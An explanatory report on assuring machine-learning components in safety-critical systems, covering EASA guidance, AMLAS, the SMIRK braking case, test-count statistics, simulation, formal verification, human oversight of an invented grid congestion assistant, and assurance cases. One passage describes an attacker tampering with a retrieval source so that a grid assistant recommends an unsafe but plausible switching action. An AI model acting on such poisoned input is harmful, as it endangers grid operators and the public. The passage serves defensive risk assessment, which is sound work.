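Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds a second V for learning, making a W. Developers first define the component's requirements and operating domain, prepare the data, plan the training, train the model and verify the result. Then they implement the model on the equipment that will run it and verify it again. Finally, they check that they have adequately verified the data, the training and the original requirements.

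The steps of the W largely match those of AMLAS. The main difference is in the middle of the W, where engineers turn the trained model into software for a particular processor. They may convert its parameters to less precise numbers to make it faster, and the converted model can give different outputs from the one they tested. The W makes this conversion a stage with its own verification, whereas AMLAS deals with unsuitable hardware during deployment. AMLAS also leaves a developer with an argument to put to any assessor, while the W produces evidence that matches a particular regulator's objectives.

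The published guidance is EASA's concept paper for level 1 and 2 machine-learning applications, Issue 02. According to an EASA conference paper (2026), level 1 covers AI that assists people, and level 2 covers AI that cooperates with them and may act automatically under their oversight. These are not the SESAR levels of automation. The congestion assistant would be at level 1.

EASA published a successor, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of consultation. It adds level 3 (advanced automation) and techniques such as reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that AMLAS covers only in part. It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current roadmap.

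Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It intends them first for the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act and possibly for others later. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to incorporate this general framework into the rules for each domain. In September 2026, EASA was still moving towards domain-specific requirements, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and EASA's conference paper from that month lists only the first proposal. An air traffic control centre that buys an AI tool now can therefore use detailed guidance, but has to expect the binding text to differ from it.

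According to the conference paper, a tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This idea would suit power grids, but the congestion assistant would not currently qualify for such an exemption. Its power-flow check ignores voltage and stability, so the verification is incomplete, and the check uses the same grid data as the model, so it is not independent.

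Outside aviation, the general reference on functional safety and AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, and AI techniques by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements. The standards committees have been drafting a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. A grid company that wants to cite it in a contract should check which parts are final, because a supplier can't demonstrate compliance with a draft that may still change.

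### SMIRK, a complete worked case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team believes was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not create it. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a car simulator. Its image-recognition model is now dated, but the team published the data, software and safety case, so outsiders can follow the evidence from one stage to the next.

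The operating domain was deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. The hazard analysis found that SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or brake for no reason, which the driver can't prevent. To limit needless braking, the team added a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. If this network rejects an image, SMIRK does not brake.

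The team generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. It divided them by figure, so that the verification data contained only human figures and shapes the model had never seen. Engineers from a company other than the one that led development ran the verification on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection of unfamiliar images |
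| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as specified, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced twice as many false detections as the requirement allowed. About half were pyramids, and the rest were children it had drawn an inaccurate box around, so braking for them would have been correct. With the second network added, SMIRK met this requirement but missed almost 18 times as many nearby pedestrians.

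Borg and colleagues concluded that the model met every requirement, but their detailed results are less reassuring. The second network added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 (92%) were of one figure, a male construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, so the network probably treated his clothes as unfamiliar. He is also the figure most likely to be standing in a road. An average over all pedestrians hides this problem, and so do the results for male pedestrians unless the reader knows that he was the only man in that group.

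The last row of the table shows a fault in the hand-off between stages. The specified requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results are judged against a limit of 3%. The measured 2.3% is within the 3% limit but exceeds the specified 1%. Either limit might be defensible, but a safety case needs a single limit, with a record of who changed it and why.

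The team then tested the complete system. Its list of distances, speeds, angles and figures gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians. The team chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely reduced the car's speed. In 13 other scenarios, which used simple shapes, SMIRK never braked. Testing every pair of values would have exposed the congestion assistant's Sunday problem, which involves low load and a double outage, but it can miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide.

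Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their simulator. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery hardly varied, and only scripted objects appeared in it. All human figures had the same radar signature. Their work shows that a team can complete AMLAS and that the resulting safety case is large even for a tiny operating domain. It doesn't show that the method makes a product safer on a real road.

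Newer work comes closer to equipment that people depend on, but has not closed this gap. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) follows EASA's guidance and applies it to PYCASX, an airborne collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. It defines the AI component's operating domain in more detail than earlier work on the same use. This advances the first step of the W, but it is not evidence from flights. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to put responsible AI into practice. Many propose designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluate them in realistic production settings.

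### How many tests a failure rate requires

AMLAS requires a test for each requirement but does not specify how many test cases are enough. For a requirement on failure rate, a short calculation gives the minimum number.

Let *p* be the true probability that a recommendation is unsafe. If the tests are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants to rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. This means that a model with such a rate should have at most a 5% chance of passing every test:

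(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001, the result is 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 tests without a failure. The assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a year (an invented figure, like the others in this example), so 2,995 tests equal about 18 months of normal use. For small *p*, the number of tests needed is close to 3/*p*.

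| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free tests | Equivalent in normal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 unsafe | 299 | 8 weeks |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 18 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 200,000 | about 599,000 | 300 years |

The last row shows the target of 0.01 unsafe actions a year for the assistant, the check and the controller together. Nobody can confirm that rate by watching the whole system, which is one reason to divide the budget into parts. To show that the check misses fewer than 5% of unsafe recommendations, the company has to test it on 59 of them, and the check has to catch them all. Showing that the controller misses fewer than 10% takes 29, again with none missed. At two unsafe recommendations a year, collecting 59 would take almost 30 years, so engineers have to construct them.

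A developer is unlikely to demonstrate that a model meets the requirement unless its failure rate is well below the limit. A model with a true failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 meets the requirement but has only about a 5% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. For a 50% chance, its failure rate must be about 1 in 4,300, and for a 90% chance, about 1 in 28,000.

If one of the 2,995 tests fails, the developer can only claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 while allowing one failure takes 4,742 tests, or more than two years of normal use, and the developer has to choose this plan before testing starts. If the developer plans 2,995 tests and extends them to 4,742 only after seeing a failure, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the developer corrects the model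 after a failure, the count starts again with new test cases, because the developer has seen the old ones.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 10% of recommendations now arise on Sundays with low load and two lines out, but only 30 of the 2,995 tests cover such days. If the model makes an unsafe recommendation in 1 in 20 of these cases and never elsewhere, its true rate is 1 in 200, or ten unsafe recommendations a year instead of two. It still has a 21% chance of passing all the tests. If 300 tests covered such days, matching their share of real recommendations, the chance would be about two in ten million.

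Filling the verification data with difficult cases, as advised, helps to find weaknesses, but the failure rate measured on those data is not the rate in use. The company needs a representative sample to estimate the rate in use and a separate set of difficult cases to look for faults.

Independence between test cases matters just as much. Consecutive images from one scene in SMIRK's verification set are nearly identical, and the human figures came from only 1,848 scenarios with three people, so the set contains far fewer independent samples than images. For the whole system, 25 successful braking tests would show only that SMIRK fails to brake less than 11.3% of the time, and only if the tests were a random sample of real situations. On the grid, six recommendations on one windy afternoon depend on the same forecast and may all be wrong, so they are weaker evidence than six independent tests.

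### What simulation can and cannot show

Waiting 18 months for each model version is impractical, especially if the grid changes in the meantime. Simulation is faster. At ten seconds per situation, 2,995 situations take just over eight hours. Engineers can also simulate double outages and wrong sensor readings without endangering anyone.

However, a failure rate measured in simulation may not match the rate in the real world. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to identify the differences between the simulator and reality and show that they don't matter for safety. In their robotics example, a navigation method can give very different results in a simulator and on a physical robot, partly because simulators represent sensor noise such as reflections poorly. They suggest that a simulator may need its own approval process.

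Power grids have an advantage in simulation because the physics of power flow is well understood and companies can compare simulated loadings with measured ones. The simulator's inputs are its weak points. If it uses the same database of line limits as the power-flow check, a wrong limit will make an unsafe recommendation look safe in both. The simulation includes only the kinds of sensor fault that someone has programmed. It also can't reproduce how a tired controller responds when five other proposals are waiting.

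More simulated tests would not correct these errors. After a million simulated days, the statistical uncertainty would be negligible, but the line limit would still be wrong. The company therefore needs some evidence from real operation, even if there is too little to establish the rate by itself. It can replay recorded days that the developer has never seen, and it can run the assistant in shadow mode. Six months of shadow operation would yield 1,000 recommendations. If none were unsafe, that alone would show a rate below about 1 in 330. Shadow operation is more valuable as a check on the simulator. If the simulator predicted the loadings that the instruments measured on those days, the company has a reason to believe the simulator's other results, at least for similar conditions.

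### Proof instead of tests

Formal verification considers every input in a stated range rather than a sample. A program either proves mathematically that none of them can lead to a forbidden output or finds one that does.

Many neural networks consist of simple units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases, and a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, far too many to examine. Verification programs reduce the number by calculating the range of each unit's total. If a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the total is between 0.5 and 1.1, so the program can ignore the negative case. The smaller the range of inputs, the more cases the program can rule out.

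The classic success of formal verification is a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, that uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 units and five inputs. Hawkins and colleagues cite a proof that its alerts are consistent within the regions where they should be. With so few inputs, a verification program can check large parts of the operating domain. Later tools have handled much larger networks, and by the mid-2020s the annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters. For networks of that size, however, the proofs cover only tiny changes to one given image.

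The kind of property matters as much as the size of the network. A typical result for images is that the classification stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, a user can learn little from this about how the model performs in rain. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "a person on the track", so nobody can prove that a detector finds every person. Any proof also depends on its assumptions. A proof about the trained model does not automatically cover the version converted for other hardware, and it does not protect against a wrong coupler position.

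The congestion assistant looks like a better candidate, because engineers can define an overload exactly. Proving that the model never proposes a switching action that causes one would still be difficult, because the model takes hundreds of measurements as inputs. Such a proof may also be unnecessary, because engineers can check each proposal without analysing the model that produced it. In the simplified DC calculation, line loadings change in proportion to wind output, so a program can compute the worst case directly. For example, suppose a neighbouring line has a limit of 100 MW and would carry 80 MW after the switching, plus 0.3 MW for each extra megawatt of wind. A forecast error of 50 MW raises its load to 95 MW, so the proposal is safe. An error of 80 MW raises it to 104 MW, and the check should block the proposal.

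Extending the power-flow check in this way would handle some of the wrong forecasts that neither the model nor the present check can handle, but it would also block more proposals. A proof about the neural network itself would be most useful for components such as obstacle detectors, whose output no simple program can check, but these components also have the properties that are hardest to define.

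## Human oversight as a safeguard

The risk budget assumes that controllers catch nine out of ten of the unsafe proposals that get past the power-flow check, but nobody has measured that rate. If controllers miss 40% instead of 10%, the expected number of unsafe actions rises from 0.01 a year to 0.04, or one every 25 years. (These figures, like all others for the congestion assistant, are invented.) Like the check, oversight can fail, so the company needs evidence of how often it does before relying on it.

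### What counts as oversight

Human oversight means people have the information, time, skill and authority to notice when an AI component is going wrong and to change the outcome. A staffed control room can still lack oversight, for example when the controller is too busy dealing with a storm on another screen to notice what the AI assistant is doing.

Approving every action is not enough for oversight. A grid controller who clicks "accept" 2,000 times a year without looking at the line loadings is not overseeing the system. People can also oversee a system without approving its individual actions. Railway signallers do this with Automatic Route Setting, software that can run all timetabled trains in normal operation. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of signallers' trust in the software, describes their job as monitoring it and making sure it sets the right routes at the right time. Engineers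 say that a person who controls the process directly is "in the loop" and that one who supervises it is "on the loop". According to *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023), research in air traffic control is moving towards having people on the loop.

Oversight requires more than the power to stop a system. Switching off the congestion assistant prevents further proposals but doesn't close a coupler that a controller has already opened on its advice. Controllers must then plan the next switching action themselves, so the power to stop the assistant is of little use if they have forgotten how to do that.

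Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of these elements. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

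- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules apply to railway and aviation products only indirectly, through the laws for those sectors.

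Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors people must catch, so a grid company could satisfy every item on the list even if the people overseeing the system missed 40% of the errors.

### Three ways to divide the work

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three ways to divide work between people and AI. They don't set out the evidence for each, but much of it can be inferred from who acts.

In *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest what to do, but only the human acts. The congestion assistant and GridOptions are both in this category. The company needs to know how often controllers accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, and whether they notice an overload when the assistant proposes nothing.

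In *joint human-AI decision-making*, the human and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently, so each needs information about the other's actions. If the assistant could open couplers itself while a controller was switching lines in the same region, two actions that are safe separately might together overload a line. Tests would have to include such combinations and check whether the controller can say at any moment which tasks the AI has taken on. People and AI may also learn from each other, in which case both will have changed since the last test.

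In *full AI-based control*, the AI performs simple functions autonomously, and the human combines them to complete a task. After a fault, the system must be able to fall back to a lower level of automation. Nobody reviews individual actions, so the AI and its automatic safeguards must meet the safety target alone. The congestion assistant would miss the target by a factor of ten, because 0.1 unsafe actions a year would pass the check. The company would also have to show that controllers who haven't planned a switching action for months can take over in time.

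AI4REALNET has started preparing tests of this kind. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists 62 indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for assessing workload and trust.

### Limits on the AI's authority

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) reviews the security risks of general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure. It proposes that, by default, an AI's authority over high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions should be limited, observable and reversible, and that people should be able to take over. Its suggested measures include read-only access, narrow permissions, approval before an action takes effect, and separation between software that advises and software that acts.

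*Trustworthiness and risk assessment in the life cycle of AI for safety-critical systems* argues that a formal right to override does not guarantee effective control. In its example, an attacker tampers with a source that a grid assistant retrieves information from, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts the recommendation and sees no reason to override it, because it seems to follow procedure.

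The congestion assistant already has limited authority because it can only propose actions. Reversibility is harder to judge because a controller can close a coupler again but cannot undo a blackout that began while it was open. The company therefore has to consider what could happen before anyone reverses the action. Thapa and colleagues base their proposal on a synthesis of the literature and list the design of such limits as an open research problem. Their proposal is a sensible starting point, but they have not shown how much it reduces risk.

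### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice or to overlook a problem it hasn't flagged. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested only the acceptance of wrong advice, using an identification task. Members of the general public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

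*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts and found that wrong AI output led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%. Correct output led them to correct a mistake in another 29. Time pressure didn't change how often automation bias occurred, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

A grid company can't use that 7% as the miss rate in its risk budget, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. A miss rate counts only the cases in which the AI's advice was wrong. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of the assessments (a hypothetical number), it would have misled the experts in 27% of those cases.

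*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. The survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

Controllers do have that incentive, but checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct errors labelled as coming from AI when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In the congestion assistant's control room, accepting a proposal takes one click, while rejecting it means planning another action. The design therefore encourages acceptance, especially on busy afternoons.

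### Experiments with control-room tasks

Some of the most relevant experiments simulate air traffic control, often with students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students had to prevent conflicts between aircraft. For half of them, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged whether to act. For the others, it resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions failed on six of the 30 conflicts.

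Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. At 510 knots, an aircraft covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the minimum horizontal separation in the simulation. The share of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the groups, but it fell when students felt busier or more tired than usual. Each extra point on a ten-point workload scale reduced the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. Students did better when they trusted the automation more than usual, so high trust isn't always a warning sign. Several effects from the team's previous study did not reappear, which makes the results on workload, tiredness and trust less certain than the delay.

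Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an adviser that was right 75% of the time. They measured the *hit rate*, the share of correct advice that people accept, and the *correct rejection rate*, the share of wrong advice that they reject. The miss rate in the risk budget is 100% minus the correct rejection rate. A company needs both measures, because a controller who rejects everything never accepts a bad proposal but gets no benefit from the assistant.

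Students used the adviser's recommendation more accurately when shown how the adviser had reached it. Labelling each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall effect. When the label was "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice.

Professionals also reject good advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* describes earlier experiments in which air traffic controllers received their own past solutions, presented as automated advice, and rejected them in 25% of cases. The controllers may have distrusted the source, or they may not always solve the same conflict in the same way.

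There is much less evidence from grid control rooms. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson et al., 2022) tested a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads and voltage problems after the loss of a component. The test covered seven scenarios in a realistic replica of a control room, with and without the recommendations, but had only one pilot participant. Heart measurements suggested that the tool increased the participant's workload in three scenarios and reduced it in one. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu et al., 2024) found that AI support lowered perceived workload in a simulated chemical plant with 47 participants. Comparing work with and without AI support can show whether the support helps, but not how many of its errors people catch. No experiment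 in a grid or railway control room appears to have reported how often controllers accept wrong advice, so a grid company cannot take its 10% from the literature.

### Evidence for several options instead of one recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a different form of support, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Such a system helps people rule out unlikely options and gives evidence for and against those they want to examine, but need not recommend any. Miller wants people to rely on the evidence and stay in control of which options they explore. The congestion assistant, for example, might show three switching actions with the loadings and forecast risks of each.

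Tests of the idea have produced conflicting results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that when people classified house prices as low, medium or high, the approach improved the accuracy of their decisions and reduced their reliance on the AI, compared with a recommendation or an explanation alone. However, it slightly increased under-reliance, the rejection of good advice, compared with the recommendation.

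*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked 375 laypeople to estimate the probability that a person earned more than the median income. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
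| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that evaluative AI made decisions worse. Participants took about ten seconds longer with it than with a plain recommendation, and only 57 of the 91 opened the evidence every time. Le and colleagues had displayed some evidence by default, which may partly explain their better result. The AI in Kornowicz's experiment was also not much better than the participants, which left little room for it to improve their decisions.

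Neither experiment involved controllers. Miller intended the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, which fits a team planning tomorrow's switching better than a controller reviewing six proposals in half an hour. A company that adopts the approach still has to measure the miss rate.

### Measuring the controller's miss rate

The company could require 95% confidence that controllers accept fewer than 10% of the unsafe proposals that have passed the check, and also set a minimum hit rate. It would then have to test controllers against these requirements in a simulator before deployment. A test that allows no misses needs 29 unsafe proposals, and controllers with a true miss rate of 5% would pass it only 23% of the time. A test of 103 unsafe proposals that allows up to five misses gives the same confidence, and the same controllers would pass it 59% of the time.

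A test of human oversight must use unsafe proposals of the kind that the check misses, since controllers may spot a gross overload more easily. The test must also use a realistic workload. If controllers miss 8% of unsafe proposals in quiet periods and 40% at peaks, and a quarter of unsafe proposals arrive at peaks, the overall miss rate is 16%, twice what a test in quiet periods would show.

Air traffic researchers already build malfunctions into simulations. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes one with three eight-minute phases, in which automation is high, then low, then high but faulty. A grid company could use a similar design with much longer sessions, since eight minutes is too short for boredom to set in.

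### Supervising a system that is usually right

Even a realistic test may overestimate what controllers catch, because wrong proposals are far rarer in service than in the test. At the budgeted rates, 0.1 unsafe proposals a year get past the check, or about one in 20,000 proposals. If 20 controllers share the work equally, each will see an unsafe proposal once every 200 years on average. A controller who accepted everything would be right 99.995% of the time and would almost never learn of a mistake.

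The argument that people cannot supervise rare failures rests mainly on how monitoring affects them. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes how people who mainly monitor highly automated systems lose attention, awareness of the situation and skill. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over after a failure. In their own experiment, the automation failed once in five conflicts, so the student participants were often reminded that it was fallible. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared advice that was 65% reliable with advice that was 90% reliable. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, explaining the advice did not stop people from wrongly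 accepting it when the adviser was highly reliable.

One reply is that a better interface can direct attention to the few cases that need it. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness in a particular scenario. A controller needs to know when the assistant deserves less trust than usual. The screen could warn her, for example, that the training data contain no days with both low load and two lines out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest similar alerts for actions that the assistant has never recommended before. Such warnings don't help with errors that nobody can recognise in advance, such as a wrong sensor reading.

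Interfaces can also give people more to do. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. The system in *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* gives air traffic controllers advice only after they have made too many decisions that complicate their own work. Both designs keep people practising, which should slow the loss of skill, although experiments lasting a few hours can't show whether it does.

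Training can expose controllers to errors more often. The company could insert one unsafe test proposal per controller per month into ordinary shifts, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Twenty controllers would between them face 240 unsafe proposals a year instead of 0.1, and the company could continuously measure what share they miss. The software would have to guarantee that an accepted test proposal never reached the grid, and controllers would need to know that the tests take place.

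The other reply is to introduce the AI in stages. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to gain authority only after it has proved reliable, robust and explainable in a more limited role. This gives controllers time to learn the AI's weaknesses, but a long run of good advice may also make them less watchful. The company should therefore measure the miss rate again before each stage, since a result from the first month may no longer hold in the third year.

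These replies make human oversight more credible but don't establish a 10% miss rate for events this rare. Improving the check would make the company's target less dependent on that figure. If controllers caught nothing, the check could miss at most 0.5% of the model's unsafe recommendations (compared with 5% now) and still meet the target. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 598 unsafe test cases without a miss, which is far easier to arrange for a program than for people. The check would also need independent data. Controllers would still have a role, since they may learn by phone from a substation that a coupler shown as closed is open.

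## The assurance case: claims, arguments and evidence

The grid company now has a risk budget, test results for the model and a simulator trial of its controllers. It still has to explain why these together make the congestion assistant acceptable. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

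A test report supplies evidence for such an argument but doesn't contain the argument itself. It may show that the model passed 2,995 tests without explaining why that number is enough, or what stops the unsafe recommendations the model still makes. A certificate records an outside body's decision, usually without the reasoning.

A developer who completes a compliance checklist has shown that the product follows a standard. To conclude that the product is safe, the developer also needs the premise that any product following the standard is safe enough. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this reasoning a guideline-based argument and include it among the accepted types. Its strength depends on the standard's record, which is still short for trained models.

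Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries later adopted it. In Britain, a company may not transport gas until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its safety case. For railway signalling, the European standard EN 50129 prescribes a safety case in six parts. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, lists such rules for seven sectors in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). The guidance lists none for electricity grids, so a grid company may have to choose its own format.

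### Goal Structuring Notation

Long arguments in prose are hard to check. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its main elements:

- A *goal* (a rectangle) is a claim that the author wants the reader to accept.
- A *strategy* (a parallelogram) describes how lower goals support a higher one.
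- A *context* sets the scope within which a goal or strategy applies.
- An *assumption* (an oval marked "A") is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A *solution* (a circle) refers to an item of evidence.

Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. If arrows lead from one goal to two others, the author asserts that the upper goal is true whenever both lower ones are. SCSC stresses that the notation only documents an argument and doesn't establish that it is true.

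### A small case for the congestion assistant

The table sets out part of a case for the assistant, again with invented figures.

| Label | Element | Content | Attached to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | Goal | Controllers carry out at most 0.01 unsafe switching actions a year | |
| C1 | Context | The stated operating domain; 2,000 recommendations a year; "unsafe" means overloading another line | G1 |
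| St1 | Strategy | Multiply the failure rates of the model, the check and the controller | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The tests of each safeguard resemble the cases it meets in service | St1 |
| G2 | Goal | At most 1 in 1,000 recommendations is unsafe | St1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | 2,995 tests without an unsafe recommendation | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The check misses at most 5% of unsafe recommendations | St1 |
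| Sn2 | Solution | 59 unsafe recommendations, all blocked | G3 |
| G4 | Goal | The check's grid data share no sensors, links or cleaning software with the assistant's | G3 |
| Sn3 | Solution | A review of the data flows and a test with false coupler positions | G4 |
| G5 | Goal | Controllers miss at most 10% of the unsafe proposals that pass the check | St1 |
| Sn4 | Solution | A simulator trial with 103 such proposals, of which controllers missed 4 | G5 |

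The controllers' measured miss rate is 4 in 103, or 3.9%, which would bring the total down to 0.0039 a year. The case uses 10%, the trial's upper limit at 95% confidence, because a team with a true miss rate of 8% could have scored this well by chance.

The top goal, G1, is only that the company meets its target. A complete case would place G1 among several goals under a higher one, that the assistant is acceptably safe to use. Another of these goals would have to justify 0.01 as tolerable, and another would have to cover the safety of repair crews working on lines that a proposal might reconnect.

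Reviewers would do well to start with the assumptions, since they are stated without support. SCSC gives the example of assuming that all credible hazards have been identified. Instead of assuming this, the grid company should state as context which version of the hazard analysis the argument relies on.

### Recording doubt

A defeater is a specific reason why part of the argument might fail. For example, the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, *Defeater Cards*, 2026). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater by what they attack, and the congestion assistant's case has all three.

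| Type | What it attacks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | A claim | G3 may be false, because the check uses the same wind forecast as the model |
| Undermining | Evidence | Only 30 of the 2,995 tests in Sn1 cover days with low load and two lines out |
| Undercutting | An inference | All three rates may be right and G1 still false, because a safe proposal can become unsafe while it waits in the queue |

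The rebutting defeater is serious. In the earlier example, wrong forecasts caused 0.4 of the 2 unsafe recommendations each year. The check missed half of those and 5% of the other 1.6, a total of 0.28, or 14% of all unsafe recommendations. That is nearly three times the limit in G3. Testing would not reveal this if all 59 test cases used correct forecasts.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported until every defeater against it has been resolved. The gap in the tests therefore removes support from G2 and G1 but does not affect G5. The company can refute the defeater with more tests on such days, exclude those days from the operating domain, or openly accept the gap as a residual doubt.

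Teams often document defeaters poorly, so a later reviewer may not know why the team dismissed one. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for a one-page record, the defeater card. The card records who raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerned, why the team accepted or rejected it, what risk remains, and what should cause the team to reopen it. A change of forecast supplier, for example, would be an obvious reason to reopen the forecast problem. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to two example systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help users.

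### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator with a long list of defeaters may want a single figure for how much confidence the case deserves. One of the simplest is the Baconian probability, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes as the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. If the company resolves two of its three, it reports 2|3. The method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and it counts a trivial doubt the same as the one about the shared forecast. A team could also reach 3|3 by leaving a fourth defeater off the list.

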